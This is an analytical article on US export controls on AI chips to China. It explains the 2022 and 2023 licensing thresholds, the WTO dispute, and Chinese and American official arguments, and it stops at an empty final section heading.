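# China's "technological hegemony" charge against US AI chip export controls

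## What the October 2022 and October 2023 rules restrict, and how they reach companies outside the United States

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines used to make them. It revised and widened the restrictions in October 2023. American officials describe them as a narrow national-security measure. China's Foreign Ministry and Ministry of Commerce call them technological hegemony, meaning the use of a technological lead to hold other countries down. Much of the dispute is about how broad the rules are and who must follow them.

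The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, wrote both sets of rules. They require a company to get a licence from BIS before sending a controlled item to a controlled destination, and BIS may refuse. The October 2022 rules took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022. The main chip provisions of the October 2023 rules took effect on 17 November 2023.

### Why training takes so many chips, and who makes them

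Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, repeated an enormous number of times. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a training run of 10^25 operations would take a single A100 about a thousand years. Ten thousand of them would take five or six weeks at full speed. In practice they take longer, because each chip works on part of the job and sits idle whenever it has to wait for results from the others. Developers therefore care about the speed of the links between chips as well as the speed of the chips themselves.

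American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, but the factories are mostly in other countries. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, put the US share of world chip fabrication at 12 percent, and its share of the most advanced chips at zero. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make advanced processors. Samsung also makes memory, as does SK Hynix, another South Korean company. These manufacturers buy their machines from a few suppliers, including ASML and ASM International in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and several American firms. Every high-end chip depends on American software, technology or equipment at some point in this supply chain, and BIS based its controls on that dependence.

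### The October 2022 rules, part by part

The main rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), adds an entry for advanced chips, 3A090, to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. Sending China any chip above the entry's performance threshold requires a licence, as does sending a computer that contains one, or the software and technical knowledge for developing or producing either. Another new entry covers certain chipmaking machines, including some that deposit very thin layers of metal on a wafer.

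Other controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. An exporter who knows that a chip will go into such a machine in China needs a licence even if the chip falls well below the 3A090 threshold.

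The chipmaking control works in the same way. It applies to factories in China that produce any of the following:

- logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors (which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it);
- NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less.

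Anyone who knowingly supplies such a factory's chip production needs a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, including items not on any control list. If an exporter cannot tell which chips a Chinese factory makes, the requirement narrows to listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. Exporters also need a licence to supply Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment.

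The limits on "US persons" reach further because they apply to people rather than goods. An American needs a licence to ship a wholly Japanese machine to an advanced Chinese chip factory, arrange its shipment or service it there, even though the machine itself is outside US export law. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* reports that after BIS announced the limits, many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts. In 2023 BIS specified in the rules that the limits cover people who authorise shipments, make deliveries or service items, and exempted clerical work.

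BIS reviews most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses them by default. It considers chipmaking applications case by case when the factory in China belongs to a company headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, weighing the level of the technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which all run plants in China, received one-year licences. A temporary general licence, valid until April 2023, also let many foreign companies continue assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere. BIS expected the rules to bring in 1,700 extra licence applications a year but received fewer in the first year.

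### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

The US Commerce Department normally has no authority over a sale from Taiwan to China, but the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Suppose a server company in Taipei wants to sell an A100, which TSMC made in Taiwan, to a customer in Shenzhen. Under the October 2022 rules, the company's lawyers have to answer three questions.

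1. *How did the chip come about?* The rule applies if the chip is the "direct product" of certain listed US technology or software, such as chip-design tools. It also applies if a major piece of equipment in the factory is itself the direct product of such US technology, even if a company outside the United States built that equipment.
2. *How powerful is it?* The chip must meet the performance threshold of entry 3A090. A computer that contains such a chip counts as well.
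3. *Where is it going?* The seller must have "knowledge" that the chip is bound for China, or will go into a computer or other equipment bound for China. In BIS's usage, knowledge includes awareness of a high likelihood, so a seller gains nothing by declining to ask.

The A100 meets all of these tests, so US law treats the chip as though it were being exported from California. The company in Taipei therefore needs a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse. The company would not need a licence to sell to a customer in Osaka if no onward sale to China were expected. China's government calls this kind of reach "long-arm jurisdiction".

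BIS also wrote two versions of the rule that have no threshold for the individual chip. One covers foreign-made goods for Chinese supercomputers. The other uses the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which listed goods may be exported only with a licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. In October 2022 BIS applied the Entity List version to 28 Chinese organisations that it had put on the list between 2015 and 2021. They include seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. For these 28, even a modest processor from a Taiwanese factory now needs a US licence if it is the product of the listed US technology, while another Chinese company could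 buy the same processor without one.

The rules also cover chip designs leaving China. If a Chinese company uses American software to design an AI chip that would exceed the threshold, it needs a US licence to send the design files abroad for manufacture, for example to Taiwan. BIS advised recipients abroad to check that the sender had obtained a licence, since US law forbids anyone to proceed with a design exported without one.

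### The 2022 and 2023 chip tests

In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions at once:

- processing performance: trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation ≥ 4,800;
- transfer rate: ≥ 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions over all connections except those to volatile memory.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles. Multiplying the chip's speed by its bit length puts chips on a common scale, since most can do twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations in the same time. The calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, but leaves out "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and can double the figure on a data sheet.

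Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 624 by 8 gives 4,992. The 16-bit figure gives the same result (312 × 16). The chip's NVLink connections, which join it to other Nvidia chips, carry 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 therefore met both conditions and needed a licence.

Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculates just as fast but has slower NVLink connections. These carry 400 gigabytes a second, and the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the computer adds 64, for a total of 464. The A800 scored 4,992 on the processing scale, but the test required a chip to meet both conditions, so Nvidia shipped it to China without a licence.

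BIS closed that route in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explaining that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new test has no transfer-rate condition. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, this was the limit around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. In its place BIS put a measure of how much performance a chip packs into each square millimetre:

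- total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip;
- performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

MacTOPS is a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, as it does on data sheets, so the A100 still scores 4,992. The applicable die area includes only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

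Entry 3A090 now has two tiers. The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

Density matters because a buyer could otherwise buy more chips of a smaller size and connect them. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, but its density would still be about 6.0, which puts it in the upper tier.

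| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 624 trillion | 624 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| NVLink, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Die area, square millimetres | 826 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 2022 test | licence | no licence | no licence |
| 2023 test | licence | licence | no licence |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the new thresholds. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more avoids the lower tier only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. A lithography machine can print only about 860 square millimetres in one exposure, so to avoid the restrictions, a single-die chip must in practice have a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It does less than half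 as much arithmetic as the A100, but its links to other chips are 50% faster, since the 2023 test no longer counts link speed.

The rules are less strict for the lower tier than for the upper. Under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, a seller can notify BIS of a planned shipment of lower-tier data-centre chips to China and learn within 25 days whether it may go ahead or must apply for a licence. The entry does not cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Sellers can use the same notification procedure for such chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which include a few high-end gaming chips.

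### What else changed in October 2023

The 2022 chip controls applied to China, and from January 2023 to Macau. In 2023 BIS extended them to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Licence applications for most of these countries carry a presumption of approval, so the requirement mainly lets BIS see who is buying. Applications for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo carry a presumption of denial.

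BIS also began to require a licence to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS changed the foreign direct product rule to match, so a Taiwanese seller now needs a US licence to ship an A100 to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Ireland.

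Under the rules, a chip factory that takes orders from outside designers should treat it as a warning sign if a customer with a Chinese parent company orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors). The factory should presume that the chip needs a licence until it establishes otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added further checks.

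The same package controlled more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment licence requirements to 21 other embargoed countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It also added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Any factory outside the United States that makes chips for these companies needs a licence before delivering them.

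A Chinese developer can rent computing time from a foreign company's data centre without taking delivery of a chip, and BIS asked for comment on this gap. It asked cloud providers what further rules would be workable and how they would recognise a customer that was training a large model with possible military uses. It also invited designs for chips that work only in small groups, for instance up to 256 processors with a very slow connection to anything outside the group. BIS might exempt such chips from the controls.

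## What China's ministries charge, and how each claim stands up

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the October 2022 rules within a day. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States was acting "out of the need to maintain its sci-tech hegemony", according to the Associated Press' *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022). Reuters translated the same phrase as "technological hegemony". The translations differ because the Chinese word *keji* covers both science and technology.

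China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) followed two days later. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) reports that a ministry official was also objecting to a separate US decision, which had just added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine others. The list names foreign parties whose good faith BIS has been unable to check. MOFCOM welcomed the removals as proof that cooperation worked, and used the word "hegemony" for both the additions and the chip rules.

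| Date | Ministry | Occasion | Words in English | "Hegemony"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2022 | Foreign Ministry | October 2022 rules | "sci-tech hegemony", "weaponization and politicization" | yes |
| 10 October 2022 | MOFCOM | October 2022 rules and Unverified List | "scientific and technological hegemony" | yes |
| 16 October 2023 | Foreign Ministry | reports of new rules to come | "politicizing and weaponizing trade and tech issues" | no |
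| 18 October 2023 | MOFCOM | October 2023 rules | "unilateral bullying" | no |
| 8 January 2024 | Foreign Ministry | chip controls in general | "out-and-out economic bullying" | no |
| 27 July 2026 | MOFCOM | threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies | "AI hegemony", "hegemonic mindset" | yes |

Neither ministry seems to have called the October 2023 rules hegemony when they came out. Wang (2023), in *MOC slams new chip restrictions by US*, and the Global Times' *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls* (2023) both report MOFCOM's statement at length, but neither uses the word. Mao's comment of 16 October, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 16, 2023*, was three sentences long and came before BIS had published the rules. The Foreign Ministry cancelled its 18 October briefing because of a summit in Beijing. Mao did speak of hegemony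 on 20 October, but the transcript shows that she meant American military power. The change of vocabulary doesn't look like a softening, given what she said in January.

MOFCOM's 2026 statement moved the charge from chips to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. American officials had called for investigations of Chinese companies over distillation and raised the possibility of sanctions for stealing intellectual property. A MOFCOM spokesperson replied, in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), that Chinese models came out very close in time to the American ones, that some are among the leaders, and that many American companies distil Chinese models themselves. The first point is weak because a close release date makes it harder to have copied the newest American model but leaves plenty of time to have copied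 the one before. The spokesperson named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model, though distillation is common across the industry.

### The theory behind the word

The Foreign Ministry gave its fullest account of American hegemony in February 2023. *US Hegemony and Its Perils* has chapters on political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony. The technology chapter, subtitled "Monopoly and Suppression" in the version China Daily printed, argues that the United States first earns monopoly profits from its lead, mainly through intellectual property, then uses state power to push back foreign industries that come close to catching up. According to the ministry, the United States presents this campaign as a defence of security or democracy and recruits allies to join. The ministry's examples include the telecoms company Huawei, more than 1,000 Chinese companies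 on American sanctions lists, and American lobbying of the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment.

The ministry cites Japan as a precedent. It says the United States opened a trade investigation in the 1980s, imposed tariffs and forced Japan to sign a semiconductor agreement, after which Japan's market share fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. The case is important to the ministry's argument because Japan was, and is, an American ally. If Washington crushed an ally's chip industry for commercial reasons, its security reasons for restricting China look like a pretext.

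The first half of the story is right. American chipmakers filed a petition in 1985 under Section 301, a law that allows retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices. In the 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign producers sell more in Japan. A side letter mentioned a 20 percent foreign share of the Japanese market. In 1987 the Reagan administration decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

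The timing weakens the second half of the claim. By the Japanese government's figures, Japan's share of world chip sales peaked at about 50 percent in 1988, two years after the agreement, and fell to 10 percent only around 2019. The market-share arrangement had ended in 1996. The agreement's price floors raised Japanese memory makers' profits for a while, but they also gave Samsung room to expand, and by the early 1990s Samsung was the largest maker of DRAM. Most of the usual explanations for the long decline have little to do with Washington: a strong yen, a collapse in investment after Japan's financial bubble burst, demand for cheap memory for personal computers, and the rise of companies that design chips and leave the manufacturing to TSMC. American pressure probably contributed, but the ministry's "as a result" greatly overstates its role.

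The methods were also nearly opposite. The United States wanted Japan to buy more foreign chips and charge more for its own. It is now trying to cut China's most advanced chip factories off from American technology, which it didn't do to Japanese companies. So the precedent shows that Washington will use state power to protect its chip industry, even against an ally, but it is poor evidence of what a technology blockade does to a country or why a government would impose one.

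### Weaponised trade

Political scientists also use the term "weaponization", and one definition predates the chip rules. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Their main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other messages. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions capable of using that authority. It can watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny an adversary access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

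The chip rules fit the second description closely. The hub is American design software and equipment, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington legal authority over it. The licence requirement for other countries also has a small panopticon effect, since it lets BIS see who is buying. Washington had to lobby the Dutch and the Japanese because American control of the hub is incomplete.

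A spokesman for the US Trade Representative, quoted in *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*, replied that the controls are "targeted actions" that "relate to national security". Farrell and Newman describe a technique that a government can use for defence, commercial advantage or both, so this reply doesn't contradict the charge. By the same definition, China's own curbs on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, count as weaponised trade. The ministries are right about the method here, but they need separate evidence for the motive.

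In January 2024, Mao said the controls had gone beyond national security, according to Xinhua's *China slams US chip export control, supressing China's semiconductor industry* (2024). Her example was Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that the company had withdrawn from China. The example partly supports her claim. The card's TPP is about 5,300, higher than the A100's, so it can do serious AI work. But it has no NVLink connections and far less memory than a data-centre chip, which makes it awkward to use in large numbers for training. The card was not restricted under the 2022 test, but it was under the 2023 test, which doesn't take either limitation into account.

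To say Nvidia was "forced" to withdraw the card is a little strong, because sellers of such chips could use the notification procedure. Nvidia had also announced a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, some days before Mao spoke. Chinese gamers lost perhaps a tenth of the card's performance. The example shows that the rule affects some ordinary consumer trade, but not that it lacks a security purpose.

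### Breach of trade rules

On 12 December 2022 China opened a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against the United States, DS615, by requesting consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) gives the most thorough legal analysis of the case so far.

In its complaint, China restates the hegemony charge in legal language, alleging that the United States controls civilian goods to weaken other members' technological development and "preserve its technology edge". As evidence, China quotes the statute behind the controls, which makes it US policy to maintain "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors". China also complains that the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with roughly 1,800 under international arrangements, and that a trader may need up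 to 29 steps to work out what the rules require.

Its two main claims rest on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the core treaty on trade in goods.

Article I contains the most-favoured-nation rule. If a country grants an advantage in its export formalities to goods bound for one destination, it must grant the same advantage, immediately and unconditionally, to like goods bound for every other WTO member. The chip rules treat China worse than most destinations, and in January 2025 China expanded its complaint, adding that BIS presumes approval of licences for other countries. China doesn't have to show that any particular sale fell through, because a member may challenge a rule itself.

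Article XI forbids export restrictions other than duties and taxes, and it explicitly covers restrictions imposed through export licences. A relevant precedent comes from the same Japanese agreement that the Foreign Ministry complains about. In 1988, in a case brought by the European Community, a GATT panel ruled that Japan had violated Article XI by monitoring chip export prices and delaying export licences. A licensing system that refuses most applications looks like a more serious violation than one that delays them.

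China's other claims are narrower. It says that before the United States published the 2022 rules, it told certain chip companies to apply for licences, and so broke the duty to publish trade rules promptly. China also claims that the limits on "US persons" breach the WTO's agreement on services, and that the controls breach TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, by stopping patent owners from selling or licensing their patents. Two months later, the Foreign Ministry's paper on hegemony said the United States had pushed through TRIPS to solidify its monopoly.

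On the text alone, China has a decent case, but it lacks precedent, as Jaffe explains. No panel appears to have decided whether export controls imposed for security reasons violate Article I. The question first came up in 1949, when Czechoslovakia challenged American licensing of exports to eastern Europe. The other members treated the matter as one of security, declined to examine Article I and rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. South Korea raised a similar claim against Japan in 2019 and withdrew it in 2023. The United States, the European Union and Japan didn't use Article I when they successfully challenged China's restrictions on rare earth exports.

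### The security exception

The American defence is GATT Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls under one of several headings. One relevant heading covers action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The other covers trade in arms, and trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".

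The United States accepted consultations in January 2023 but said that national security questions were "not susceptible to review" at the WTO. It argues that each member decides for itself whether the security exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that reading, first in a 2019 case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. That panel held that members have wide discretion over what their security requires, provided they act in good faith, but that panels decide whether a war or emergency exists. It found that an emergency existed and ruled for Russia. In 2020 another panel partly rejected Saudi Arabia's defence of its treatment of a Qatari broadcaster, because the Saudi refusal to prosecute large-scale piracy had no plausible connection with the security interest claimed.

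On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed DS615, panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium. On 21 December another panel ruled against the US requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The panels took an emergency to mean something near a breakdown in relations between states, and found none that serious in either dispute. An argument that tension with China is an emergency would probably fail for the same reason.

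Jaffe thinks the United States would do better with the heading on military supply. No panel has interpreted it in a contested case, and its wording does not require an emergency. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls, which helps the American case. But the controls apply to every buyer in China, so a panel would have to decide whether selling chips to an online retailer, for example, counts as "indirectly" supplying an army because the army might end up with some of them. Czechoslovakia objected in 1949 that practically anything can be part of a country's "war potential", and that the treaty mentions only military establishments. China's complaint about an "overstretched" concept of security is much the same argument and deserves an answer, which no panel has yet given.

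Jaffe concludes that China's case is "a close call", and that the American defence is somewhere between a close call and likely to succeed. That seems about right. Both governments are therefore too confident, the Foreign Ministry when it declares a violation and the United States when it denies that anyone may ask whether there was one.

Which side is correct may never be settled. China has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but the case had not gone to a panel as of Jaffe's article in spring 2026. China could have requested a panel 60 days after filing. It has used that procedure against India, obtaining a panel in 2026 on its second request after India blocked the first, Third World Network reports.

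One likely reason for holding back is that a victory would have little effect. The losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States blocks appointments. By early 2026 a group of 130 members had failed for the 95th time to restart the selection, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. A defeat would give the controls legal backing. A broad ruling against security-based export controls could also hurt China, which now has many of its own. Washington wants to stop panels from ruling on security measures at all. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) describes the US attempt to have WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI.

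### Harm to the governance of AI

On 18 October 2023, the day after BIS published its revised rules, Xi Jinping announced a set of principles for governing AI. The official text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), opposes forming "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also states that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI".

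The Initiative doesn't mention the United States or chips. Chinese state media made the connection when the Global Times presented it alongside the previous day's export rules. Most of the text is about other subjects, such as testing AI systems according to risk, keeping them under human control and giving developing countries a larger voice, possibly through a new United Nations institution. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* describes it as both an echo of British and American safety proposals and a defence of China's access to AI.

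China pursued both projects in later proposals. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. He listed a chip shortage among the obstacles, again without naming the United States.

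The controls have not made cooperation on AI impossible, if that is what the claim of harm means. On 1 November 2023, two weeks after the new rules, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain. In 2024, each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN. Their officials met in Geneva that May for the two governments' first talks devoted to AI, and in November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

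A weaker version of the claim, that the controls hinder cooperation, holds up better. In Geneva the Chinese side spent part of the one-day meeting protesting against American restrictions, and the Biden administration left office without a second round. But the controls can't explain everything that went wrong afterwards. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement and the United States refused, as did Britain, which had no chip dispute of that kind with China. That September a White House official told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI altogether. The Trump administration's dislike of global AI rules would have been an obstacle whatever BIS did about chips.

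China also argues that countries can't share in governing a technology they aren't allowed to build. In January 2024 Mao framed this as a matter of development, accusing the United States of denying poorer countries "the right to a better life". The restriction on China is real and intended. As written, the October 2023 rules delay purchases by most of the other countries they cover and make those purchases somewhat less private. China has proposed an equal right to AI hardware as a principle, but no treaty obliges the United States to supply the hardware.

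MOFCOM is still open to talks. In the July 2026 statement on "AI hegemony", its spokesperson threatened "all necessary measures" but also asked Washington for more dialogue on AI.

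## The American national-security defence, and what the evidence says about it

American officials reject the word "hegemony", but in 2022 they said they were seeking a technological lead. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out this aim on 16 September, three weeks before the October 2022 rules, in a speech that the White House published. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. It now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced logic and memory chips. Citing the restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced the Russian military to use chips from dishwashers, Sullivan argued that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as keep technology away from them.

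At a public briefing on 13 October, BIS said the new controls reflected the approach in Sullivan's speech and repeated his phrase about the lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022). Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, used almost the same words in November but applied them beyond Sullivan's examples, which were chips. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo on the U.S. Competitiveness*, she promised to keep "as large a lead as possible" in computing, biotechnology and clean energy.

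By April 2023 the administration's language had changed. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) said the United States was protecting its foundational technologies "with a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. He denied Beijing's charge that this was a "technology blockade". He said the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries "intent on challenging us militarily".

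Raimondo made the same argument about the October 2023 rules, telling reporters that "the vast majority of semiconductors will remain unrestricted" (Boak, 2023, *Biden's chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions on*). She was blunter that December at the Reagan National Defense Forum. *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (Martin, 2023) reports that she warned an audience including chip executives that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold and the new chip let China "do AI", she would control it "the very next day".

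In October 2024, Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, set out four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

1. Which sensitive technologies are, or will probably become, foundational to US national security?
2. In which of them does the United States have a clear advantage that competitors will try hard to erase, and in which is it behind and open to coercion?
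3. Do competitors have immediate substitutes, from home or from third countries?
4. How broad a coalition could the United States build around the control, and could it last?

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told the student news service Medill on the Hill that the questions suggested a more moderate and realistic view than Sullivan's remarks two years earlier.

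### Why the controls reach civilian buyers

None of the four questions is about who is buying. Older American policy did depend on the buyer, as Emily Kilcrease of the think tank CNAS explained at a conference of the USSC, a research centre in Sydney. Officials tried to distinguish civilian from military users in China, and they allowed most commercial sales as long as they were confident the US would stay one or two generations ahead.

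US officials now justify controlling sales to civilian buyers too by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese strategy for moving technology, staff and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s and has chaired the Communist Party commission in charge of it since 2017. If the strategy works as intended, a civilian buyer's promise about how it will use a chip gives little assurance, because the armed forces can ask for the chip or the results later. American inspectors can't easily check how a chip is used because they need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a buyer.

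The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the uses that worried officials: weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, faster military planning and logistics, autonomous military systems, and human rights abuses. In 2023 the bureau added electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and named facial recognition as a surveillance concern.

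There is good evidence that the Chinese military wants American AI chips. Researchers at CSET went through its public purchasing records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. The total would still be small if secret purchases were many times larger, and a smuggler could carry 97 chips in a few suitcases. A China-wide control is much better at stopping a company from assembling tens of thousands of chips than at stopping purchases this small, and the companies that assemble so many are mostly civilian. Military-civil fusion therefore justifies the breadth of the rules only if the main danger is that the armed forces will use the large models that civilian companies train.

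That is plausible, but it is uncertain how freely such models reach the Chinese military. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai of CNAS argued in 2021 that American officials often describe military-civil fusion as already achieved when it is largely an aspiration. Beijing promotes it partly because the barriers between its arms industry and its private companies have been so high.

### Security or primacy

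The "as large of a lead as possible" of 2022 can be reconciled with the "narrow slice" of 2023, because a government can want the largest possible lead in a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. The lead is how far ahead the United States tries to stay in each controlled technology, and the size of the yard is the number of technologies it controls. Sullivan said roughly this in 2024, when he called the fence high for sensitive technologies and the yard small "in the context of broader commerce".

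This reasoning is consistent, but it would suit a mainly military technology such as stealth coatings better than AI chips. The same chip can train a targeting system, a translation service or a model that looks for new drugs, so the largest possible lead in AI chips is also a lead in much of the economy. Kilcrease adds that the original idea behind "small yard, high fence" was a lead of one or two generations. Sullivan dropped that limit but kept using the phrase.

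Commercial dominance is nonetheless a poor explanation for the controls, which cost American companies sales and give Chinese buyers a reason to switch to Huawei. A government that mainly wanted to dominate China's chip market would sell to it. Trump administration officials used this argument to defend some chip sales in 2025. The speeches support a narrower charge than China's, that American officials sought primacy in AI computing because they believed military power would depend on it. The Foreign Ministry is right about the primacy, but it hasn't shown that the security motive is a pretext. Raimondo's promise about clean energy is the hardest statement to reconcile with the American account, although the Biden administration never imposed comparable export controls on clean energy technology.

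### The size of the yard

In November 2022, Raimondo put annual trade between the United States and China at more than $750 billion. That autumn, Nvidia and two American makers of chipmaking equipment, Applied Materials and Lam Research, expected the new restrictions to cost them about $6 billion in Chinese sales over a year, equivalent to less than 1 percent of that total. The comparison is rough, because many of Nvidia's chips go to China from Taiwan and don't appear in American trade figures, but it supports the description of the controls as a "small yard".

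The amount of trade the controls affected later grew. In 2022, Nvidia expected to lose $400 million of sales a quarter on the A100 and its successor, the H100. When the Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of sales in a single quarter, even though the H20 does far less arithmetic than either of those chips. Demand for AI chips had grown enormously in between, so the controls can cover a growing share of trade even when BIS leaves the thresholds alone.

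BIS expanded the rules in 2023 to cover more countries, more machines and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Bloomberg's *Biden Trade Curbs Helped Stop Another China Shock, Sullivan Says* (2024) reports that affected countries and companies accused the United States of moving the goalposts. Sullivan replied that he was "not looking to expand it needlessly". Six weeks later, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 names to the Entity List.

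Officials answer that a fixed rule would soon be useless. Raimondo said in 2022 that policy had to adapt as technology and threats changed, and Nvidia's redesigned chips showed that she was right about the thresholds. The argument is less convincing as a defence of the controls' China-wide scope, because an official can describe almost any expansion as closing a loophole.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected to the October 2023 rules. WTTL's *Commerce Strengthens Oct 7 Semiconductor Rules* reports its argument that excessive controls imposed by one country could damage the American industry without improving security. Foreign customers would buy elsewhere, leaving American companies with less money for research. Raimondo replied at the Reagan forum that national security "matters more than short-term revenue", which doesn't fully answer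 an objection about long-term revenue.

Others thought the restrictions were too narrow. In a set of responses published by Brookings, Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass called Sullivan's "de-risking" insufficient and said decoupling was essential.

### Lost American sales

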